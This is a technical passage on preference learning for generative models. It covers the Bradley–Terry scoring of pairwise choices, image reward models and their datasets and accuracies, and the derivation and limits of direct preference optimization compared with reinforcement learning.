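The two outcomes separate around $\sigma=1$. Above that level, the distribution of noisy values has a single peak at 0, and below it, the distribution has two. *Score Shocks* (Sarkar, 2026) derives the threshold for pairs of symmetric peaks in general and shows that the boundary between the peaks amplifies errors in the network's predictions, so a small error there can send a sample to the wrong side.

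Many diffusion models add a little fresh noise at each step by drawing the next value from a bell curve around a predicted mean. Lai and colleagues explain why these steps must be small. If a step removes only a little noise, the possible next values roughly form a bell curve, and the model needs little more than a good estimate of its mean. After a long step, the possible values might cluster near −1 and 1, which no single bell curve can describe. *Blurring Diffusion Models* (2022) states that a model can learn the data distribution exactly if the steps are small enough and the network is flexible enough. *Denoising* (2024) likewise concludes that steps built on the best squared-error guesses produce, in the limit, samples that match the data.

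Blur thus depends on how one runs the network as well as on the loss. *On the Asymptotic Mean Square Error Optimality of Diffusion Models* (Fesl, Böck and colleagues, 2024) proves that sampling from a noisy observation without adding fresh noise converges to the conditional mean under mild conditions. The path in the table also has no fresh noise, but its steps are different. For the same small reduction in $\sigma$, a sampler designed for fresh noise moves about twice as far towards the guess, and the noise restores the lost spread. In the earlier bell-curve example, where data and noise have equal variance, omitting the noise from such a sampler halves the noisy reading, which is the L2 optimum. The equation behind the table multiplies the reading by 0.707, which gives the result the same variance as the data. In *Geometry-Aware Discretization Error of Diffusion Models* (2026), low values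 of one sampler setting gave restorations that clustered around the conditional mean after 50 steps, and higher values gave much more varied ones.

Several restoration methods use sampling to avoid producing an average of the possible originals. *Diffusion Model for Generative Image Denoising* (2023) samples from those originals and can start from the noisy photograph instead of pure noise. *Deblurring via Stochastic Refinement* (2021) makes one initial prediction and draws several restorations from it. Someone restoring a family photograph could get several sharp versions this way, but the training objective has no term for which one the family would prefer.

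Reducing the L2 loss as far as possible isn't the goal either, because with a finite training set the exact optimum can only reproduce training images. Dodson and colleagues trained one model on 1,000 small photographs and another on 50,000, and drew 256 samples from each. They counted a sample as memorised if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. By this test, 92.2% of the first model's samples were memorised and none of the second's were.

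### Realism and preference

Models trained with L1 or L2 losses can achieve low error and still produce unrealistic outputs. Adversarial losses and diffusion can correct much of this. But people don't always prefer realistic outputs, because real examples vary in quality. Large collections of photographs include motion blur, awkward crops and captions that don't fit the picture.

If 30% of the photographs captioned "a dog on a beach" are out of focus, a model that matches the distribution perfectly will also produce out-of-focus pictures 30% of the time for that caption, and even an ideal observer can only guess which pictures are real. If preference training removes the out-of-focus pictures and leaves the others unchanged, the ideal observer will be right 65% of the time. Perceptual quality has then got worse by the distributional definition, though most users would call the change an improvement.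 The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is $\ln(1/0.7)\approx0.36$, so the usual penalty for departing from the reference model discourages this improvement along with harmful changes.

Wrong captions can lead a model to produce realistic images that don't match the prompt. For example, if captions often miscount the dogs, the model will draw realistic dogs in the wrong number. Measures of realism alone won't detect the mistake, but a person who sees the prompt beside two outputs can.

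Preference training also favors realism over low reconstruction error, since people usually choose a sharp picture over a blurred one. But adversarial losses and diffusion can remove blur without human judgments, so the main reason to collect preferences is to train for qualities other than realism. Developers can also remove poor examples from the training data or fine-tune on better ones, if they can find or make enough of them.

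An early demonstration came from text, where blur was not a problem because language models already sample their outputs from a distribution. Stiennon and colleagues took their reference summaries from Reddit, where users had summarised their own posts. An unnamed reviewer of *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020), the conference version of the study, remarked that such references are usually noisy. The researchers first trained a language model to imitate these summaries. They then trained a reward model on people's choices between two summaries of the same post, and fine-tuned the language model to raise the reward model's predicted score.

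If a model reproduced the distribution of the references exactly, people would choose its summary of a post over the reference 50% of the time, because both would be draws from the same distribution. The large imitation-trained model reached 43%, and the much smaller comparison-trained one reached 61%. An imitation-trained model could pass 50% by producing only its most probable summaries, but it would then no longer match the distribution of the references.

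A comparison-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters still won about 65% of the time after the researchers controlled for length. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that this model also summarised news articles without any training on news summaries. On a scale from 1 to 7, raters scored its summaries above the human-written references at equal length.

Better reference summaries might also have helped. Stiennon and colleagues did not train a model to imitate new summaries written at the same cost as the 64,832 judgments, so the advantage over imitation may come partly from the quality of the Reddit summaries.

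## From pairwise choices to a score

The reward model that Stiennon and colleagues trained had to give every summary a score, but its training data recorded only which of two summaries a person chose. Preference data for images and speech have the same form. Developers usually turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people choose one output over another depends only on the difference between the two scores.

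### Scores from votes

Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the scores of outputs A and B. The model is

$$P(A\text{ chosen over }B)=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Solving for the gap gives

$$r_A-r_B=\ln\frac{P}{1-P}.$$

If 75 of 100 people choose A, the odds are 3 to 1 and the score gap is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. A 90% majority corresponds to a gap of 2.20, and a 99% majority to 4.60.

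Score gaps add up, so the model can also predict choices for pairs that nobody has judged. If 75% choose A over B and 75% choose B over C, the gap between A and C is 2.20, and 90% should choose A over C. Prashnani and colleagues used this to save labour when they built PieAPP. They needed labels for 81,480 pairs of distorted images, asked people about 62,280 of them and calculated the rest from fitted scores.

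The best-fitting scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. This is the same as minimising the logistic loss, which for a chosen output $w$ and a rejected output $l$ is $-\ln\sigma(r_w-r_l)$. With 75 votes for A and 25 for B, the average loss at a gap of $z$ is

$$L(z)=-0.75\ln\sigma(z)-0.25\ln\sigma(-z),$$

and its slope is $\sigma(z)-0.75$. The loss falls as long as the predicted share is below 75% and rises once it is above. It is 0.693 at a gap of 0, 0.562 at 1.10 and 0.799 at 3. A gap of 3 predicts a 95% majority, and the 25 votes for B make that overconfidence more costly than having no opinion at all.

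If all 100 people choose A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Large datasets often have only one vote per pair, which makes those pairs look unanimous. If scores were fitted to each pair separately, the gap would grow without limit. A neural network is more constrained because it gives similar images similar scores, and some votes on similar pairs will conflict.

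### Why a score has no absolute meaning

Adding 10 to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged, so the predictions stay the same. The votes determine those differences, but the zero point is arbitrary.

Suppose people compare two good pictures of a lighthouse and 75% choose the first. They then compare two smeared, crooked ones, and again 75% choose the first. Scores of 1.10 and 0 fit both pairs equally well. If some people also compare a good picture with a smeared one, the scores will show which pair is better, but not whether the better pair is any good. Allowing ties doesn't help either, since two excellent pictures and two terrible ones can both tie.

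Judges normally compare outputs for the same prompt, so adding a constant to the scores of all outputs for one prompt doesn't change any prediction. An image of a lighthouse that scores 2 is therefore not necessarily better than an image of a dog, made from a different prompt, that scores 1. PieAPP also has a separate scale for each reference photograph, but it fixes the constant by giving the photograph a score of zero. A prompt has no reference image that could be used this way.

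Published scores therefore need careful interpretation. *Human Preference Score* (2023) multiplies its raw values by 100 only to make them easier to read. Its successor, HPSv2, gives well-known image generators averages between about 23 and 28, while the later HPSv3 gives a different set of them averages from −0.24 to 10.55. None of these numbers marks a pass or a fail. Readers can still compare averages from the same scorer if every generator received the same prompts, because the unknown constant for each prompt then shifts all the averages equally.

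An anchor can give the scale some absolute meaning. For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) added 57,759 high-quality photographs to their comparisons as an upper reference point, so a score can at least be compared with that of a good photograph. Annotators can also rate quality directly. For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) had annotators rate each image on its match to the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness before ranking it against others, but their reward model's loss uses only the rankings.

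### What the model assumes

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that all judges share a single scale. It therefore cannot represent cycles, in which most people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, or groups of judges with opposite tastes. If half the judges love watercolours and half dislike them, the fitted score averages the two tastes and may not match any judge's.

Choices must also depend only on the difference between two scores, not on an image's position on the screen or how alike the two images are. Suppose B is a copy of photograph A with a faint scratch, and 99% of people choose A over B. C is a watercolour of the same scene, and people split evenly between A and C. The model gives A and C the same score, so it predicts that 99% will choose C over B. But people who prefer the photograph to the watercolour would probably put up with a faint scratch, so the real split between C and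 B would be much closer to even, and no set of scores could reproduce all three results.

Another assumption is that the judgments are independent, given the scores. This fails when choices share a judge's mood or unusual taste, or when some choices follow from others. For *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) had one annotator rank the four images in each of 107,515 groups and counted every ranking as six comparisons, 645,090 in total. Six separate choices have 64 possible outcomes, but four images can be ranked in only 24 orders, so a ranking contains less information than six independent votes.

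*Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings. It treats a ranking of four images as a series of choices: the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. The probability of each choice is $e^{r}$ for the chosen image divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over the images still available. With two images, this is the Bradley–Terry model. A ranking of four images then counts as three choices instead of six pairwise comparisons, although the choices still come from one person.

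The Bradley–Terry model fits well under good conditions. Prashnani and colleagues took six sets of 15 distorted photographs and collected 100 responses on every pair within a set, 630 pairs in all. The response shares predicted from the fitted scores were close to the measured ones. But the raters were judging similarity to a visible original, which leaves much less room for taste than choosing between two pictures of a dragon.

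### Training a reward model

A fitted list of scores covers only the outputs that people compared. A reward model computes a score $r(c,x)$ from a prompt $c$ and an output $x$, so it can also score new outputs. Training runs the chosen and rejected outputs through the same network and reduces

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(r(c,x_w)-r(c,x_l)\bigr).$$

Each step raises the chosen output's score and lowers the rejected one's, with a weight equal to the probability that the model assigned to the wrong choice. This weight is 0.5 when the scores are equal and 0.047 when the chosen output scores 3 points higher, so training concentrates on pairs that the model ranks wrongly or separates by only a small margin.

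Developers start from a network that already relates images to text. For PickScore, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, fine-tuned a version of CLIP, which had learned to match pictures with captions. The model turns the prompt and the image into two lists of numbers, and the score is their inner product times a learned factor. Fine-tuning took less than an hour on eight GPUs. For a tie, the researchers set a target of 50% for each image, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

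Xu and colleagues found training harder. Their network soon began to overfit, learning peculiarities of the training pairs that didn't carry over to new ones, and they got better results by freezing some of its layers. Going from about 1,000 training prompts to 8,000 raised accuracy only from 63.1% to 65.1%.

Ma and colleagues also changed the output, so that HPSv3 computes a mean and a standard deviation for each score. It then averages the Bradley–Terry probability over both bell curves, which moves uncertain predictions towards 50%. For example, a mean gap of 1.10 normally gives 75%, but only about 66% if each score has a standard deviation of 1.4. The change raised accuracy on their own test set from 76.3% to 76.9%. Replacing CLIP with a vision-language model of about 7 billion parameters gave a much larger gain of 13.4 points.

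### Who judged the images

Four datasets account for much of the published work on image preferences.

| Dataset | Judges | What they compared | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (April 2023) | Trained annotators | Rankings of 4 to 9 images per prompt | 136,892 pairs |
| Pick-a-Pic (May 2023) | Users of a web app | Two images for the user's own prompt, with ties allowed | 583,747 training examples |
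| HPD v2 (June 2023), for HPSv2 | 57 contractors | Rankings of images from nine generators and real photographs | 798,090 choices |
| HPDv3 (August 2025), for HPSv3 | 9 to 19 screened annotators per pair, and Midjourney users | Two images, from 16 generators or real photographs | 1.17 million pairs |

The Pick-a-Pic judges wrote the prompts themselves, so they knew what they wanted. The app showed two images, replaced the rejected one with a new image and repeated this until the user changed the prompt. Successive comparisons therefore share an image and a judge. Wu and colleagues calculated that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that occur more than 50 times account for 34.9% of the examples. Kirstain and colleagues gave frequent prompts less weight in training to limit their effect.

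Paid annotators judge images made from other people's prompts, and their employers choose whose judgments to use. Wu and colleagues hired people without special training in art, gave them written principles for weighing image quality against how well the image matched the prompt, and had ChatGPT rewrite many prompts into plain sentences. Ma and colleagues admitted only annotators who gave the expected answer on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, which 20 professional artists had judged beforehand. For training, they kept only pairs with agreement above a threshold, which the paper gives as 90% in one place and 95% in another. This removes many mistakes, but also the pairs on which careful people differ. The Midjourney part of the data has no such filter, and its labels are the users' own selections.

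### Accuracy compared with people

Researchers test a reward model on held-out pairs and measure how often the image people chose gets the higher score. This accuracy doesn't measure confidence, so a prediction of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

It also has a ceiling below 100%, since people disagree. If 75% of people choose A over B, a model that always picks A matches a random person 75% of the time. Two random people match each other only $0.75^2+0.25^2=62.5\%$ of the time. A model can therefore beat a typical individual just by matching the majority, as in BAPPS.

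The table gives the accuracies, in percent, that Ma and colleagues list for four reward models on the four test sets. The last row gives human accuracy, as reported by the researchers who built each dataset.

| | ImageReward | Pick-a-Pic | HPD v2 | HPDv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward (2023) | 65.1 | 61.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore (2023) | 61.6 | 70.5 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 (2023) | 65.7 | 63.8 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
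| HPSv3 (2025) | 66.8 | 72.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| People | 65.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 | – |

The human figures for ImageReward and HPD v2 measure agreement between two annotators. Wu and colleagues also compared single annotators with the averaged ranking of several and found 85.0% agreement, slightly above HPSv2's 83.3%. Xu and colleagues found that researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time, more often than annotators did.

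Kirstain and colleagues call PickScore's 70.5% superhuman because their human experts scored 68.0%. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, guessing the choice of a stranger who had a picture in mind. With only 500 test examples, each figure has a sampling error of about two points, so the lead is weak evidence. The scoring also gives half a point when either the user or the model, but not both, declares a tie, so always answering "tie" earns at least half the points, and the random baseline is 56.8% instead of 50%.

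HPSv3's accuracy ranges from 66.8% to 85.4% depending on the test set, so a percentage means little without the name of the test. HPD v2 is the easiest of the four test sets for every model in the table, partly because it includes generators of very different quality. Its annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing images from GLIDE and Stable Diffusion 2.0, but only 62.1% of the time for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and CogView2. The 2023 models do much worse on HPDv3, which contains images from newer generators such as FLUX.1-dev. HPSv3 has a large lead there partly because it was trained on data collected in the same way, but it also scores highest of the four models on the other three test sets.

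Reward models are better at ranking generators than at predicting single choices, because their errors partly cancel when averaged over many images. Ma and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.94 between HPSv3 and human rankings of generators, and 0.81 for PickScore.

The 2023 accuracies no longer reflect what reward models can do, though the older data are still in use. *FestDPO* (2026) uses a second version of Pick-a-Pic, with 851,293 pairs over 58,960 prompts. The largest collection is now far larger than these four. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 5 million votes from the comparison site Arena.

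### Three meanings of human preference

A claim that a model "improves human preference" can rest on people's choices, a model's predictions of those choices, or an automatic quality metric used to label pairs. All three can produce data in the same format, a prompt with a preferred and a rejected output, and the same loss can be used to train a model on any of them.

A recorded choice is direct evidence of a person's preference, but only for one person on one occasion. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same source of images, Pick-a-Pic, with different kinds of preference labels. In one set of experiments, the researchers let a synthetic formula decide which image was preferred, to check whether their method could recover a known answer. In another, they used the recorded choices of the 631 users with the most comparisons and predicted 50 held-out choices for each, so only this set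 tests the method on what people wanted.

When a reward model labels preferences, its errors carry over into the labels. HPSv3 picks the wrong image in 23% of the pairs in its own test set, and a developer who uses it to label new pairs will train on similar mistakes. These mistakes may be systematic, in which case adding more labels won't average them out. Kirstain and colleagues noticed that when PickScore and CLIP disagreed, PickScore often chose the more attractive image, sometimes even though it matched the prompt less well.

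General-purpose AI models also serve as judges, and their verdicts can differ from each other and from people's. Ban and colleagues compared a fine-tuned image generator with the original. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the fine-tuned version's image 66% of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 57% of the time. The researchers had selected that version partly by Gemini's verdicts, which may have raised Gemini's figure. In live voting on Arena, their final version gained 69 rating points over the original. On the usual scale, where 400 points mean odds of ten to one, that means people chose it about 60% of the time.

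Labels from a metric or a rule may involve no human judgment. Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025), in *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, trained a small model on "preferences" for odd numbers over even ones, and more than 90% of its outputs became odd. This is a reasonable test of whether the training works, since anyone can check whether a number is odd.

Replacing human judgments with a metric can cause problems if no one checks that the two agree. A popular predictor of beauty matches 76.8% of the choices in HPD v2, but on Pick-a-Pic it scores 56.8%, exactly the random baseline. For image enlargement, a developer could label the output with the higher PSNR, a rescaled L2 error, as preferred. Training on those pairs would again favour the blurred average, because the labels would contain the same information as the reconstruction loss.

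## How direct preference optimization works

A reward model scores outputs but does not change what the generative model produces. To change the outputs, Stiennon and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring summaries more probable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that, under ideal conditions, training directly on the preference pairs can produce the same final model. This method, DPO, needs no separate reward model and generates no new outputs during training.

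### The best model for a given reward

Both methods start from the same objective. Write $p_\theta(x\mid c)$ for the probability that the trained model produces output $x$ from input $c$, and $p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)$ for the same probability under the reference model. Training should maximise

$$E_{x\sim p_\theta}\bigl[r(c,x)\bigr]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}\bigr).$$

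The first term is the average reward of the model's outputs. The second is the penalty for departing from the reference model, weighted by β. With β = 0.1, a departure that adds 1 to the KL divergence increases the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

The best model has an exact formula. Leave out the input $c$ to shorten the notation, and write the divergence as an average over the model's outputs. The objective becomes

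$$E_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[r(x)-\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right]=-\beta\,E_{x\sim p_\theta}\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}}\right].$$

The denominator on the right looks like a probability distribution, but its values need not add up to 1. Dividing by their sum $Z$ fixes that:

$$p^*(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_x p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

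In terms of $p^*$, the objective equals $\beta\ln Z-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p^*)$. Training cannot change the first term. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the distributions are identical, so the best model is $p^*$. It multiplies each output's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1.

This formula is hard to use directly because $Z$ is a sum over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{235}$ possible outputs of 50 tokens. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum by approaching $p^*$ through many rounds of generating and scoring outputs.

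### Removing the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,x)=\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}+\beta\ln Z(c).$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both outputs in a pair answer the same input, so $\beta\ln Z(c)$ occurs in both rewards and cancels. The predicted probability that people choose A over B is then

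$$\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x_A\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_A\mid c)}-\beta\ln\frac{p^*(x_B\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_B\mid c)}\right).$$

Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that among reward functions that differ only by such constants, exactly one has the form $\beta\ln(p/p_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for some model $p$. Fitting the model's probabilities can therefore replace fitting scores.

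The DPO loss for a chosen output $x_w$ and a rejected output $x_l$ is the usual logistic loss with these scores:

$$L=-\ln\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l),\qquad \hat r=\beta\ln\frac{p_\theta(x\mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x\mid c)}.$$

The implicit reward $\hat r$ is positive for outputs that training has made more probable and negative for those it has made less probable. For a language model, computing the loss only requires running two finished texts through the trained model and the reference model. The probability of a finished image is harder to compute for a diffusion model, so the diffusion version of DPO uses denoising errors to estimate the ratio between the trained and reference models' probabilities.

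In the original method, the reference model generates both outputs in each pair and people label which one they prefer. Developers often reuse pairs from another model instead. If they can't obtain that model to use as the reference, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first fine-tuning on the preferred outputs and using the result, so that the reference is at least close to the data.

### What one training step does

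The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. For one pair it is

$$\nabla_\theta L=-\beta\;\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)\,\bigl[\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(x_w\mid c)-\nabla_\theta\ln p_\theta(x_l\mid c)\bigr].$$

The bracket sets the direction of the step, raising the log-probability of the chosen output relative to the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ weights each pair by the probability assigned to the wrong choice, as in training a reward model. It starts at 0.5 because the model is initially identical to the reference. The β in front scales every step equally.

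Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the chosen output by 2 and lowered that of the rejected output by 3. With β = 1, the implicit rewards differ by 5, so the pair's weight in the gradient is 0.007 and the pair has almost no further effect. With β = 0.1, the rewards differ by only 0.5, so the weight is still 0.38 and the pair continues to change the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weight could make a language model degenerate.

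The direct preference optimization loss depends only on the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected outputs, so it can fall even if both outputs become less probable, an effect called likelihood displacement.

### How β magnifies a majority

Take an input with two possible outputs, A and B, which the reference model produces equally often. If 75% of people prefer A, the Bradley–Terry scores differ by $\ln 3$. Inserting this difference in the formula for the best model gives

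$$\frac{p^*(A)}{p^*(B)}=\frac{0.5}{0.5}\,e^{(\ln 3)/\beta}=3^{1/\beta}.$$

| β | Odds of A to B | Share of A | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 to 1 | 55.5% | 0.006 |
| 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 0.368 |
| 0.1 | 59,049 to 1 | 99.998% | 0.693 |

With β = 1, the model produces A as often as people prefer it. With β = 0.1, the default used by Rafailov and colleagues, the odds in favor of A rise to 3 to the tenth power, or about 59,000 to 1, so the model almost never produces B. A 60% majority becomes 98%, and a 51% majority becomes 60%.

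The penalty does little to prevent this. Dropping B entirely adds $0.1\times0.693\approx0.07$ to the penalty, while the average reward rises by half of $\ln 3$, about 0.55. Almost never producing B is right if the aim is always to give the output that most people like better, but not if the other 25% want something different and the model should sometimes provide it.

At β = 1, the model's outputs match the votes only if the reference model produces both outputs equally often. If the reference model produced A only 1% of the time, the best model with β = 1 would produce it 2.9% of the time. With β = 0.1, the share would be 99.8%, so a small β can overcome a strong initial tendency towards the less popular output.

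None of this is specific to DPO, because reinforcement learning with the same scores and the same β has the same optimum. A training run may stop well before reaching it.

Unanimous votes are harder to handle because no finite score gap fits them best. If every recorded vote is for A, the DPO loss keeps falling as B's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of β. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes a remedy by Azar and colleagues called identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO rewards the probability of winning a comparison, which can't exceed 1, instead of the log-odds that DPO rewards.

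In the example with two equally likely outputs, suppose each output competes against a random draw from the reference model, and identical outputs tie. A wins 62.5% of these contests and B wins 37.5%. With β = 0.1, the optimal odds of A over B are $e^{0.25/0.1}$, about 12 to 1. Unanimous votes for A would raise them only to $e^{0.5/0.1}$, about 148 to 1. The survey reports that DPO overfitted in a small synthetic test in which IPO did not.

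### What the equivalence assumes

DPO is guaranteed to produce the best model for people's preferences only if those preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the pairs cover the possible outputs, the network can represent $p^*$, there is enough data, and training finds the minimum of the loss. The effect of a failed assumption depends on which one fails, and only some failures favour reinforcement learning.

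DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model both assume the Bradley–Terry model, so both can go wrong when it doesn't fit people's preferences. Suppose two thirds of people choose A over B, two thirds choose B over C, and two thirds choose C over A. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores for A, B and C are equal. Both methods then leave the reference model unchanged.

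Gaps in coverage affect DPO more. Suppose a third output, C, never occurs in the comparisons, and the reference model produces A, B and C equally often. With β = 1 and 75% of votes for A over B, the loss is lowest whenever A is three times as probable as B. Shares of 60%, 20% and 20% for A, B and C satisfy this, but so do 3%, 1% and 96%, so the DPO loss doesn't rule out a model that nearly always produces C.

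In reinforcement learning, the penalty applies to whatever the model produces, so it also penalizes moving towards C. C's share would reach 96% only if the reward model scored C about 4.6 points above B. That could happen, since nobody has judged C, but a score halfway between A and B would give C a share of about 30%.

*The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a general version of this difference. Methods that train on a fixed set of pairs, such as DPO, are guaranteed to reach the best model only if the data cover all possible outputs, whereas partial coverage is enough for reinforcement learning. It also proposes a hybrid that uses the fixed pairs for the preference loss and fresh, unlabelled outputs for the KL penalty. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) keep the fixed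 pairs but train several models on separate parts of the data, then combine them so that the result favours an output only if the models agree on it. Their guarantee requires the data to cover one good model's outputs instead of every possible model's, although they prove it only for models that can set each output's probability independently.

Real networks can't do that because they have far fewer parameters than there are possible outputs, so making one output more probable changes the probabilities of others too. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how this can reverse a preference even with unlimited, error-free data. Its example has three outputs with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The model has a single parameter θ, and the outputs' probabilities are proportional to $e^\theta$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. At θ = 0, all three are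 equally likely and the average reward is 2.

Now suppose almost all the comparisons are between the first output and the third. People prefer the first, so DPO raises θ to make it more likely relative to the third. But this also lowers the probability of the second output, which is the best one. The implicit rewards of the first and third outputs differ by βθ and their true rewards differ by 1, so with β = 1 training ends near θ = 1. The probabilities of the three outputs are then 66.5%, 9% and 24.5%, and the average reward has fallen to 1.85.

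A reward model with a separate score for each output would recover all three rewards from unlimited data, however unevenly the comparisons were spread. Reinforcement learning on those scores would move θ in the opposite direction, to about −1, and raise the average reward to about 2.42. Gopalan and colleagues prove their result for large β, where the model stays close to the reference, but the calculation at β = 1 gives the same result. They also propose AuxDPO, a variant that adds adjustable variables to the loss to make up for the model's limited flexibility. In their tests on language models, AuxDPO matched held-out human preferences better than DPO.

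### DPO or reinforcement learning

With flexible enough models and enough data, the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning depends mostly on how much computation and engineering each needs. DPO needs only the preference pairs and an ordinary training loop, while reinforcement learning requires training a reward model, generating new outputs throughout the run and keeping the process stable. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences* that for diffusion models, each update has to wait for new images and their scores, which makes training computationally demanding and hard to spread across machines.

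Early comparisons also favoured DPO on quality. Rafailov and colleagues compared it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. GPT-4, used as the judge, preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written references about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither method had used in training, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the references 36% of the time, and PPO's 26%.

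The researchers also used both methods to steer a model towards positive film reviews, with an automatic classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's own scores. Both methods had the same objective, so this result suggests that PPO was optimising it badly. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the researchers couldn't get a publicly available PPO dialogue model to do better than the pretrained model Pythia-2.8B, which had no preference training. A year later, *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reported that well-tuned PPO surpassed DPO.

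In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) cite academic, industry and open-source comparisons in which training on the current model's own outputs beat training on a fixed set of pairs. They find this puzzling because a reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the votes it was trained on, and generating more outputs adds none. They also prove that if the reward model and the generative model can express the same set of scores, the two methods have the same optimal solutions, however few pairs there are. With a reference model, the proof also requires that the network can represent the best solution. When data is missing, there can be many optimal solutions and the two methods may reach different ones, so the proof is consistent with the result on coverage.

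Swamy and colleagues' preferred explanation is that judging is often easier than producing. A fairly simple rule may be enough to recognise a good summary, while writing one takes much more. Training a reward model first amounts to looking for a simple rule that explains the votes, and reinforcement learning then searches only among generative models that do well under such a rule. DPO has to search directly among many more models. Swamy and colleagues tested this on summarisation, using the DPO loss for both kinds of training so that a difference in algorithm couldn't explain the results. They found more support for this explanation than for the alternatives, including better control of the KL divergence and the wider range of data that a reward model can use, though they don't claim to have ruled those out as contributing factors.

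*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which method does better when one of the models isn't flexible enough. It also covers online DPO, which repeatedly draws new pairs from the current model, has them labelled and applies the DPO loss. The analysis assumes unlimited data and measures success by the original objective, reward minus the KL penalty.

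| Which model is flexible enough | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| Both | Neither; both reach the optimum |
| Only the reward model | Reinforcement learning is never worse and sometimes better, even than online DPO |
| Only the generative model | DPO is never worse and sometimes better |
| Neither, with identical limits | Reinforcement learning and DPO tie; online DPO can beat both |
| Neither, with different limits | Depends on the case |

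Drawing new pairs from the current model improves coverage, but it can't make up for a network that is unable to represent the best model. The new pairs also need labels. If a reward model provides them, online DPO no longer avoids the need for a reward model and will learn that model's mistakes.

Shi and colleagues ran small experiments with a language model of 774 million parameters and a separate model that served as the true reward. When they froze half of the language model's layers but kept the true reward, reinforcement learning did better than online DPO. When they left the language model fully trainable but used a deliberately weak reward model, online DPO did better.

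Shi and colleagues argue that, for text, the generative model usually has the harder task. A reward model only has to score a finished text. A generative model has to choose the first token according to how good the possible continuations will be, which depends on both the reference model and the reward. But developers often make the reward model much smaller. Shi and colleagues mention a 6-billion-parameter reward model paired with a 175-billion-parameter language model.

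The harder task also needs more data. Shi and colleagues construct a problem with two-token outputs in which only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's error in estimating the reward shrinks in proportion to $d/n$, while the error of a reward model fitted on the assumption that few features matter can shrink in proportion to $k\ln d/n$. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, the numerators are 1,000 and 69. The estimator that achieves the second rate is slow to compute, and a practical one has a weaker guarantee, proportional to the square root of $k\ln d/n$. But in an experiment with 1,000 to 9,000 real preference pairs, an ordinary reward model also predicted choices better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce.

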